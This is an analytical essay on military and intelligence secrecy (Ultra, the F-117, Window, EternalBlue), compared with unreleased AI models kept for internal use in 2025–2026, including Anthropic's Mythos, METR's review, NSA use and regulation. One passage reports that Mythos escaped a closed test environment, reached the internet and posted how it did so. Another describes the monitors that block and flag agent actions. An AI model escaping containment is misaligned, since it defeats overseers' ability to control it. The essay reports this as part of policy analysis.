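### Deterrence and the case for revealing a secret

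In this model, the only value of an unused secret is the chance to use it later. Axelrod and Iliev left deterrence for later research, although a weapon the enemy knows about may deter him every day.

Green and Long use Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the problem. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told the Americans about it. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so without that belief there is no deterrence.

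Beliefs about military strength do not always match the facts. In the later Cold War, Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain sight on deck. American ships had better weapons but carried them inside their hulls, so they looked less impressive.

Telling the enemy may not work either. In the film, an American general dismisses news of the machine as a trick. A government that claims it can find an enemy's submarines may meet the same disbelief, and proving the claim invites countermeasures.

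Green and Long suggest deciding whether to reveal such a capability by asking whether the holder has other ways of doing the same job and whether the adversary could easily counter it. In their article on peacetime competition, they conclude that states are more likely to reveal one when they have other ways of doing the job and the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

They give an example at each extreme, one of a capability worth hiding and one of a capability worth revealing. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. It made sense to hide the programme because the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the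 Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. This made sense because the Americans had other sources, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

The timing model can take account of this with a small change. In its original form, a secret that fails leaves its holder with nothing. If the holder would still have something worth R, the comparison between acting and waiting gives

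T = w(P − S)(V − R)

When the holder has a good substitute, R is close to V, so the threshold is close to zero and even a modest political gain justifies using the secret. The Americans had other ways of listening to Soviet pilots if they lost one, but Bletchley had no substitute for reading Enigma.

Green and Long also think that the holder of a weapon can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what the weapon can do and lying about how it does it. Their example is American stealth in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained documents showing what Western technology the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was trying to steal. The Americans allegedly used these documents to feed the Soviets false information about stealth and other subjects. By 1988 the CIA had found no Soviet system designed to counter stealth aircraft.

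The evidence that the deception worked is weak. The claim about stealth comes from a man who helped run the campaign for the CIA, and the Soviets would have needed years to build a countermeasure even with accurate information.

In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated another danger, that revealing a capability may help the technology spread, and Green and Long replied in the same exchange. Green and Long's two tests concern one adversary and its countermeasures, but other governments watch demonstrations too. A government that cannot counter a new weapon may still learn that such a weapon is possible and start building its own. Revealing only the effect gives imitators less to work from, just as it does adversaries developing countermeasures. But imitators would still learn that the idea works, which may take more resources to find out than anything else in a new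 field.

Mahnken proposes five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability. The table applies them to Ultra in 1943 and the F-117 in 1988.

| Mahnken's criterion | Ultra, 1943 | F-117, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| How important the rival would think it | Very important | Very important |
| How the rival's organisations would respond | Probably with new ciphers, once they had proof | With more spending on air defence |
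| How fast the rival could counter it | Possibly within months | About ten years, by American estimates |
| How much effort that would take | Moderate | Very large |
| How easily the holder could take the next step | With great difficulty | Fairly easily, since the B-2 was almost ready |

The criteria clearly favor hiding Ultra and revealing the F-117, which is what the two governments did. They are less useful for deciding when to reveal a capability, because nearly all the answers for the F-117 would have been the same in 1983. The main difference is that the B-2 was still years away then.

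Mahnken also considers revealing things to make a rival waste money. A government might show off an obsolete project or a technical dead end and hope that the rival tries to copy or counter it. It might even hint at a weapon that does not exist. But a rival who sees through one bluff will be harder to convince later, even if the weapon is real.

### Revealing a secret in a crisis

Mahnken writes mainly about long rivalries in peacetime, as do Green and Long. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ask when a government should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. They used a mathematical model rather than historical cases because governments hide or exaggerate their strength, which makes the surviving record uneven.

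The model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, in a long competition where each side's gain is the other's loss. Neither knows exactly how strong or determined the other is. War is costly for both, so a state may gain by correcting a rival's mistaken view of the military balance before fighting starts. The team found three situations in which it makes sense to reveal a secret weapon:

- The holder is much stronger than its rival realises. It can reveal the weapon as a substitute for threatening or using force.
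- The two sides are about equally strong, but the rival's leaders are taking unusual risks, perhaps because they think they are already losing. Seeing a new weapon may make them reconsider.
- The holder's forces have performed badly in another war. It can reveal a new weapon to compensate, so that rivals do not judge its strength by the defeat alone. Jensen expects Russia to do this because of its losses in Ukraine.

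The rival must also notice the weapon and draw the intended conclusion. Jensen therefore wants governments to combine a demonstration with diplomacy and to understand well how the rival's leaders get their information. He warns that revealing a weapon under pressure could escalate the crisis or give the rival time to prepare a defence.

The advice about risk-taking leaders is the hardest to accept. Jensen says a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might have more to do with palace politics and economic decline than with military judgement. If so, learning more about American weapons might not change the leaders' minds, and the United States would have given up the secret without gaining anything.

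A model with two states also leaves out any third country that is watching. In 1986 the United States was far stronger than Libya, so showing Gaddafi the F-117 might have fitted the first situation. But the Soviets would have seen it too, and they were the ones the Air Force wanted to surprise. The report illustrates its findings with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, which make the reasoning easier to follow but do not test it.

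### Window: a secret that both sides had

Window was the British code name for strips of foil that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so it returned a strong echo, and a falling cloud of strips could hide the aircraft. The British could have begun using Window in the spring of 1942, but they held it back for more than a year because they feared the Germans would copy it and use it against radar in Britain.

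The Germans had already tested similar strips, which they called Düppel, and had kept them secret for the same reason. They were so afraid of giving the British the idea that they restricted even their own research into defences against the strips.

By July 1943 much of the German bomber force was occupied elsewhere, Britain had radar that was harder to jam, and Bomber Command was losing a great many aircraft. Churchill approved the use of Window, and the RAF first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July.

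| Raids | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main raids of the Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943, without Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

The raids on Hamburg killed more than 30,000 people. For the RAF, the first night was much safer than its recent raids, but losses rose with each raid. A violent thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last night. The Germans were also adapting. They sent up single-seat fighters whose pilots looked for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires, and ground controllers broadcast the position of the whole bomber formation instead of guiding each fighter to one target. Later they fitted night fighters with radar on a longer wavelength, which the RAF's radar-jamming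 strips did not match. On the night of 30 March 1944, the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg.

If the RAF had used Window throughout the Ruhr campaign and lost bombers at the 2.8 per cent average rate of the four Hamburg raids, it would have saved about 350 aircraft, most of them carrying seven men. The real saving would have been smaller, since the Germans would have started adapting in March instead of July.

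The timing model needs two changes to fit this case. First, R must be negative, because using Window could end the secret and the Germans might then turn it against British radar. This raised the threshold. Second, R must vary over time. As the danger from German bombers declined, R rose towards zero and the threshold fell, even though the foil had not changed.

The Germans could also have ended Window's surprise on any night by dropping their own strips over Britain. Each side was hiding a technique that the other already knew, and neither realised this. By 1943 the British had more to gain from using it first, because they were sending far more bombers to Germany than the Germans were sending to Britain. The Germans used Düppel, their version of Window, over Britain from that autumn, but they had too few bombers to benefit much. The British delay is therefore easier to defend for 1942,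 when Bomber Command was smaller and German retaliation more dangerous, than for the spring of 1943.

### EternalBlue: a secret that someone stole

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing system. It let an intruder take over a vulnerable computer through a network without the user doing anything. The agency reportedly used it to gather intelligence for more than five years.

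In the model's terms, it had high P and high S. As far as is known, nobody outside the agency repaired the flaw during those years, and the targets apparently did not notice the intrusions. The holder of such a secret should use it often, as the NSA seems to have done.

But a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of EternalBlue, by means that remain unclear, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked users' files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed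 North Korea.

Ultra could not have failed in this way. If the Germans had learned that the British were reading Enigma, they could have changed the cipher, but they could not have used Bletchley's methods to attack British hospitals. But a thief who copies a software exploit has the same weapon as its owner, and the owner's country may have many vulnerable computers.

If the holder loses an amount L when the secret fails, R is −L. For the long-lasting secret with cover in the earlier table, V falls to zero when L is about 5.6 times as large as the best single opportunity. Without cover, V falls to zero when L is only about 1.5 times as large. When L is above these thresholds, the holder would do better to give up the secret safely if it can, which for a software flaw means telling the manufacturer.

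An intelligence agency may get that calculation wrong, because it receives the intelligence while hospitals and companies bear most of the damage from a theft. It also has little experience to guide it, and for five years keeping EternalBlue secret would have seemed harmless.

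## AI models used inside their developers before release, 2025–2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. An agent is a program that uses a model to work through a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault, then testing the result. The agents ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so competitors learned the number only because the company published it. Using a model internally adds little to the risk of losing the advantage, so by Axelrod's reasoning a developer should use it for small gains as well as large ones.

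### What the models do

Much of the work these models do is programming. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of internal deployment, reports that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the company's new code by May 2026, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they used to. More code does not mean proportionally faster progress, because somebody has to check it. Human review had become the slowest step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

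Models also help plan and run experiments. Anthropic compared the next steps its researchers chose during their work with those a model proposed. Gentic.news reported that the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Many of these experiments are meant to improve the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

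That remark comes from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which explains how the version of a model that staff use can differ from the one that customers buy. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, change experimental software and start training runs. An outsider who tests the public version therefore learns only part of what the same model can do for its developer.

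### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, contains the most detailed figures any developer has given about its internal use of AI. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Anthropic used "leads" to mean AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a model at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, but Anthropic found none at AL5.

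Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to judge how much of the work AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that there is no standard method for this. Another company's figure on the same scale therefore might not be comparable.

The percentage also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger in practice, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if the tasks it leads weren't delaying anyone.

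Anthropic also published figures on supervision. A monitoring program checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reached a person. In a sample week in July, 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, or 12 per cent counting only research done by AI. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic considered these shares conservative because it classified work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

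*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking other measures, including the share of a company's research budget spent on capital, such as computers, rather than staff. Auditors could probably check this share more easily than an AI system's reading of Slack messages. For now, the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, a problem CSET raises in *When AI Builds AI*.

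### An outside look at Anthropic's data

In May, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic then gave METR much more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

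METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It attributed most of the extra speed to AI, perhaps 80 per cent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, and that models working alone had contributed much less.

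The main public evidence is an index called AECI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

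Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In March, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that they actually worked about 1.55 times as fast. By October, users of the latest internal model were reporting a factor of 12, but METR treated their reports as very weak evidence.

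The employees could be right about their own tasks without contradicting METR. If tasks that took 55 per cent of the time went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, all the work together would take about half as long. Training runs, for example, still need computers and time, however quickly someone writes the code.

METR also disclosed three recent models that Anthropic had not released, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the index, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, which customers could already use. Within two days, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported these scores in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The article added that superintelligence would arrive in four months at this pace, which goes far beyond METR's findings.

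In its technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the difference matters, because the public scores alone could also reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. But 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the unreleased models add only modest support for a lasting change.

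Readers cannot check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial interest both in appearing to be ahead and in keeping its methods private.

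### How long models stay inside

Models usually spend months in internal use and testing before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Developers announce releases but seldom say when their staff began using a model, so published dates rarely show how long this period lasted.

The article's main example was an OpenAI model that in July 2025 reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI announced the result immediately but did not plan to release the model for months.

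The dates for two later OpenAI models are also incomplete. In *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, so the work must have begun before then. OpenAI started giving the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to subscribers within days. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model that wrote them was still unreleased. It had also been the source of a claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

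| Model | First known internal use or result | Restricted release | Public release | Known gap before outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026, end of training | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, as planned | About 4 weeks |
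| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026, end of training | | | |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 manuscripts | September 2026 | | | |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026, end of training | | | |

The training dates come from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical document about the model, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The gap for Astra is a minimum because OpenAI had begun internal work on it before 7 August. Model 2 had been finished for at least three months when METR's report came out. METR also listed a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

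Outsiders learned of these models in several ways. OpenAI announced its mathematical results because they made good publicity. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report in August, and AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* highlighted its score of 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's own test of research tasks. Models 3 and 4 became known through METR, and Mythos through a leak. Government testers can also reveal what they have or have not received. Incidents outside a company attract attention too, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI software. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions the hack as the reason OpenAI paused some of its training.

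### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos when a misconfigured website exposed internal company documents in March 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the model, refers to leaked information about "Capybara", the model tier that includes Mythos. Competitors learned from the leak that a stronger model was coming, but they did not get the model itself.

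On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and said it was too good at attacking computer systems for a general release. The company gave it to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme whose partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security firm CrowdStrike. The organisations were to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day flaws.

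By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The company was then extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. (Another news site gives 150 as the total.)

Some people doubted that danger was the real reason for the restriction. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* calls the phrase "too dangerous" a publicity tactic that OpenAI had used years earlier with its GPT-2 model. Anthropic benefited from the attention, but the restriction also had a practical purpose. Several of the partners were large software companies that could have contradicted exaggerated claims about flaws in their own products.

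A model is harder to secure when dozens of organisations have access to it than when it stays inside one company. Each new partner given access to Mythos added staff and computer accounts that Anthropic did not control. Press reports claimed that people outside the programme had gained unauthorised access to the model.

#### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, which carries out cyberattacks as well as collecting intelligence, was among the users. Axios first reported this in April, citing two sources, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The NSA's use of the model was awkward for the Pentagon, which the agency is part of. In February the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply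 chain risk".

In June, the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos and advising on its use in offensive operations. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The newspaper could not establish whether the engineers were helping with live operations, or whether the agency had used Mythos in any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

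Other outlets made the story sound more definite. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions operations against China and Iran, but the article says only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. In August, Antipov's *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (2026), published on a Russian security site, claimed that the NSA was secretly testing the model on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. The origin of that claim is unclear. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) is another unverified story, about the NSA's own systems.

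The reports by Axios and the *Financial Times* make it likely that the NSA had Mythos and was preparing to use it for attacks. There is no good public evidence that the agency has used Mythos to break into any particular foreign network.

### What governments see

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, but the American government made that decision for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June the Trump administration told OpenAI to limit the model's release, according to Ubergizmo's *The U.S. Government Just Put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Under Lock And Key* (2026). On 25 June, Washenko reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (2026) that the first customers needed government approval.

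President Trump also signed an order setting up voluntary safety tests for new models. The tests let officials see models before the public can use them, but the public learns little about the process. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of its details were confidential. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models. The agency had a leading part in the tests, but its deputy director did not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

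NSA officials who test a model for dangerous abilities can also learn whether it would be useful to their own agency. Nothing published shows that the NSA has used the tests to choose tools for its operations, but a confidential process would make such use hard for outsiders to detect.

Britain has no major AI developer, so it depends on foreign companies for access to their models. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with them. Axios reported in April that British intelligence services could use Mythos through the institute. But in September the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

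In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not list them all or say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on keeping its access.

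### Restriction and concealment

Mythos was publicly known after 7 April. Anthropic had named it, described its main ability and identified some of the organisations using it. A Chinese official could read this and order extra checks on important networks, even without access to the model. The public also knew that GPT-5.6 existed and that the government was limiting who could have it.

Model 4 was closer to a secret, since the public had no score for it until METR's report. But Anthropic gave METR the score and let it publish within weeks of the end of training. Anthropic did hide what was speeding up its research. Competitors therefore knew roughly how fast the company was moving, but not how to do the same.

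No public evidence shows a government hiding a lead in AI under rules like those for Ultra, which required Allied commanders to give the enemy another explanation before they acted on a decrypt. The closest recent cases are the confidential American tests, the NSA's refusal to discuss Mythos and the reported request to keep models from Britain. In each case officials withheld information or access, but nobody has shown that they invented a false explanation.

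An NSA team could be using a model to find flaws in foreign software without the public knowing, while letting its targets believe that careless employees had given it access. The agency kept EternalBlue secret for years, and the British kept Ultra secret for about three decades, so a lack of evidence after a few months is only weak evidence that this isn't happening.

### What holding a model back costs

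No developer has published an estimate of the revenue it lost by delaying a model, but the sums could be large. *AI Frontiers* put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, and a developer earns nothing from customers for a model they cannot use. Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic finished three between July and October 2026, so by the time it was ready to sell the first, the third might have made it obsolete.

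The company recovers some of that value if the model helps it build a better one sooner. It may even prefer this to selling the model, because competitors would buy access and use it in their own research. Stix and colleagues worried that such incentives would lead companies never to release their best systems. The releases of 2026 do not show this yet, since Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling very capable models while using newer ones themselves.

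Restricting Mythos also left some software unchecked. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in its own products, all its customers can install the fix. But hospitals and small companies that were not partners could not use Mythos to check software written specially for them, and they had limited time to find another way. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, at first expected attackers to have comparable models about six months after the launch, but by May it expected this to happen considerably sooner.

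A general release in April would have let many more people check their software, but it would also have given attackers the model on the same day. Anthropic compromised by widening access in June. It is hard to say whether that was soon enough, because nobody has published a count of the flaws Mythos could have found that attackers exploited in the meantime.

Keeping models internal also reduces outside scrutiny. Regulators can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports of its failures, but they get none of this information about a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper examined how three sets of rules and one American bill dealt with such models as of January 2026.

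| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | Mainly the company's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
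| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms, and only for New York | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | No enforcement until external release | Code, data and the model itself on request, if officials know which company to ask |

Neither state law provides for an independent check of the summaries, though a developer's public account may understate what is happening inside the company. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public August version of Anthropic's risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An official who had only the public version could not have noticed the difference. The finding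 does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since its researchers were themselves unsure how to read the data.

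## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Several writers have compared AI with older secrets, but apparently nobody has published a detailed comparison of internal AI use with Ultra or the F-117. The closest is *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he founded. He compares future AI development with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo expects something similar with AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work.

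Other comparisons have had different purposes. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the historian Westwick wrote mainly about how governments should fund and manage research in fields such as AI. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* treats codebreaking as an early contest between machines. Stix and colleagues looked at industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where rules restrict how companies handle dangerous products before they sell them.

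The comparison with Ultra and the F-117 that follows is therefore new, and critics have not yet had a chance to find its mistakes.

| | Ultra | F-117 before its unveiling | Unreleased AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of use | Attacks that needed an explanation | Night flights and two fatal crashes | Very few from research, more from attacks on networks |
| Length of the lead | Five years, though new ciphers could have ended it sooner | Ten years or more, by American estimates | Probably months |
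| People involved | Thousands | About 2,500 at Tonopah alone | Company staff, sometimes partners and officials |
| What a thief could take | Decrypts | Drawings and materials | The whole model |
| Effect of use on the lead | Little | None | May widen it |
| Who knew little or nothing | Germany, most Allied officers, the public | Most of Congress, and Britain until late 1985 | Mainly the public |

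### What use gives away

A company that uses a model for its own research benefits from it every day and leaves competitors hardly any traces. The holders of Ultra and the F-117 never had both advantages. Each attack on a convoy located through Ultra gave the Germans reason to ask how the Allies had found it, and the US Air Force hid the F-117 by keeping it out of combat.

Using a model to attack foreign networks is more like acting on a decrypt. The victim may discover the intrusion, wonder how it happened and strengthen its defences. But a British commander who attacked a convoy without a cover story for how he had found it could have lost the Allies their access to the whole cipher. An agency that breaks in through a flaw found by a model mainly risks losing the use of that flaw, and can use the model to look for another. Several such break-ins close together might make the victim suspect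 AI. But governments have known that such models exist since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so the victim would learn less than the Germans would have learned by discovering Ultra.

AI models can also come to light through their own actions, which a decrypt could not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so.

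### How long the lead lasts

CFR cites reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable cyberattack abilities. In June 2026 Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be about ten months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. Tang had an obvious interest in sounding confident, but a 2025 opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cited estimates that Chinese AI in general was seven to ten months behind.

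These leads are much shorter than the F-117's, and they end differently from Ultra's. The Germans were unlikely to take the right countermeasures unless they realised that the Allies were reading Enigma. AI companies are trying to build better models whether or not they know what a competitor has in-house, so hiding a model's existence from them probably gains little time. Refusing them access to the model may gain more, because a competitor that can use it can train its own model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

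A company can also stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models does if it finishes each new model before competitors match the previous one.

### Who knows, and what they could take

The people who worked on Ultra signed secrecy agreements backed by penalties, and most kept quiet for thirty years. AI researchers sign confidentiality agreements too, but they can join a competitor and take what they remember with them.

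Kokotajlo expects companies to respond by telling fewer of their own people. With AGI, he thinks only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do. He guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it. Mythos was in internal use for only six weeks before Anthropic announced it, though it must have had some of its abilities earlier, during training.

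No employee could have stolen the whole of Ultra. John Cairncross gave Moscow decrypts, but the Soviets would have needed listening stations, Bombes and trained staff to produce more. Stealth aircraft were also hard to copy. Westwick reports that Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have built his SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. Radar-absorbent coatings were so sensitive to temperature and humidity that one Lockheed manager compared them to living things.

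An AI model is easier to steal because it is a file. The thief still needs many powerful chips to run it, but avoids the cost of training it. According to AI Frontiers, the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security in 2024, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the world's most capable attackers. Google said its Gemini 2.5 model met the second level. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

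Like EternalBlue, a stolen model would work for the thief as well as for its owner.

### Does using the model widen the lead?

A decrypt about a tanker could help the British sink it, but it did not help them build a better Bombe. The codebooks the navy captured in 1941 helped Bletchley keep reading Enigma, which preserved the advantage without making it much larger.

An AI model can help researchers build its successor, which can then help with the next one. Stix and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop and worry that people would find it increasingly hard to oversee. But such a loop does not necessarily widen the gap between companies. Suppose one company is six months' work ahead of another at their present speed. If only the leader doubles its speed, it will be twelve months' work ahead after six months. If both double their speed, the gap stays at six months' work, and the second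 company reaches the leader's current position in three months instead of six.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic's competitors also use AI in their research, and nobody has published a comparable independent estimate for them, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's lead was growing.

### Who stays uninformed

Secrecy about a new weapon often keeps information from the holder's own side more effectively than from its rivals. According to Westwick, Soviet analysts read about stealth in American trade magazines while the Pentagon briefed only a few members of Congress, who had to persuade their colleagues to fund something they could not discuss. The Pentagon did not tell Britain, the closest US ally, about the F-117 until late 1985.

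Secrecy was convenient for the people building the aircraft, who had fewer auditors to satisfy and no public hearings to attend. Lockheed built its first test aircraft in 20 months. An AI company could also work faster if regulators, reporters and customers knew less about its models. But it would also be under less pressure to fix problems. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often fix problems only once the public can see them.

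Anthropic reportedly briefed senior officials at the American government's cybersecurity agency and its centre for testing AI about Mythos, according to Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026). But the officials depended on the company's willingness to tell them. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers who target unreleased models could learn more about them than American leaders know. The Soviet Union likewise knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did.

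### What the timing model implies

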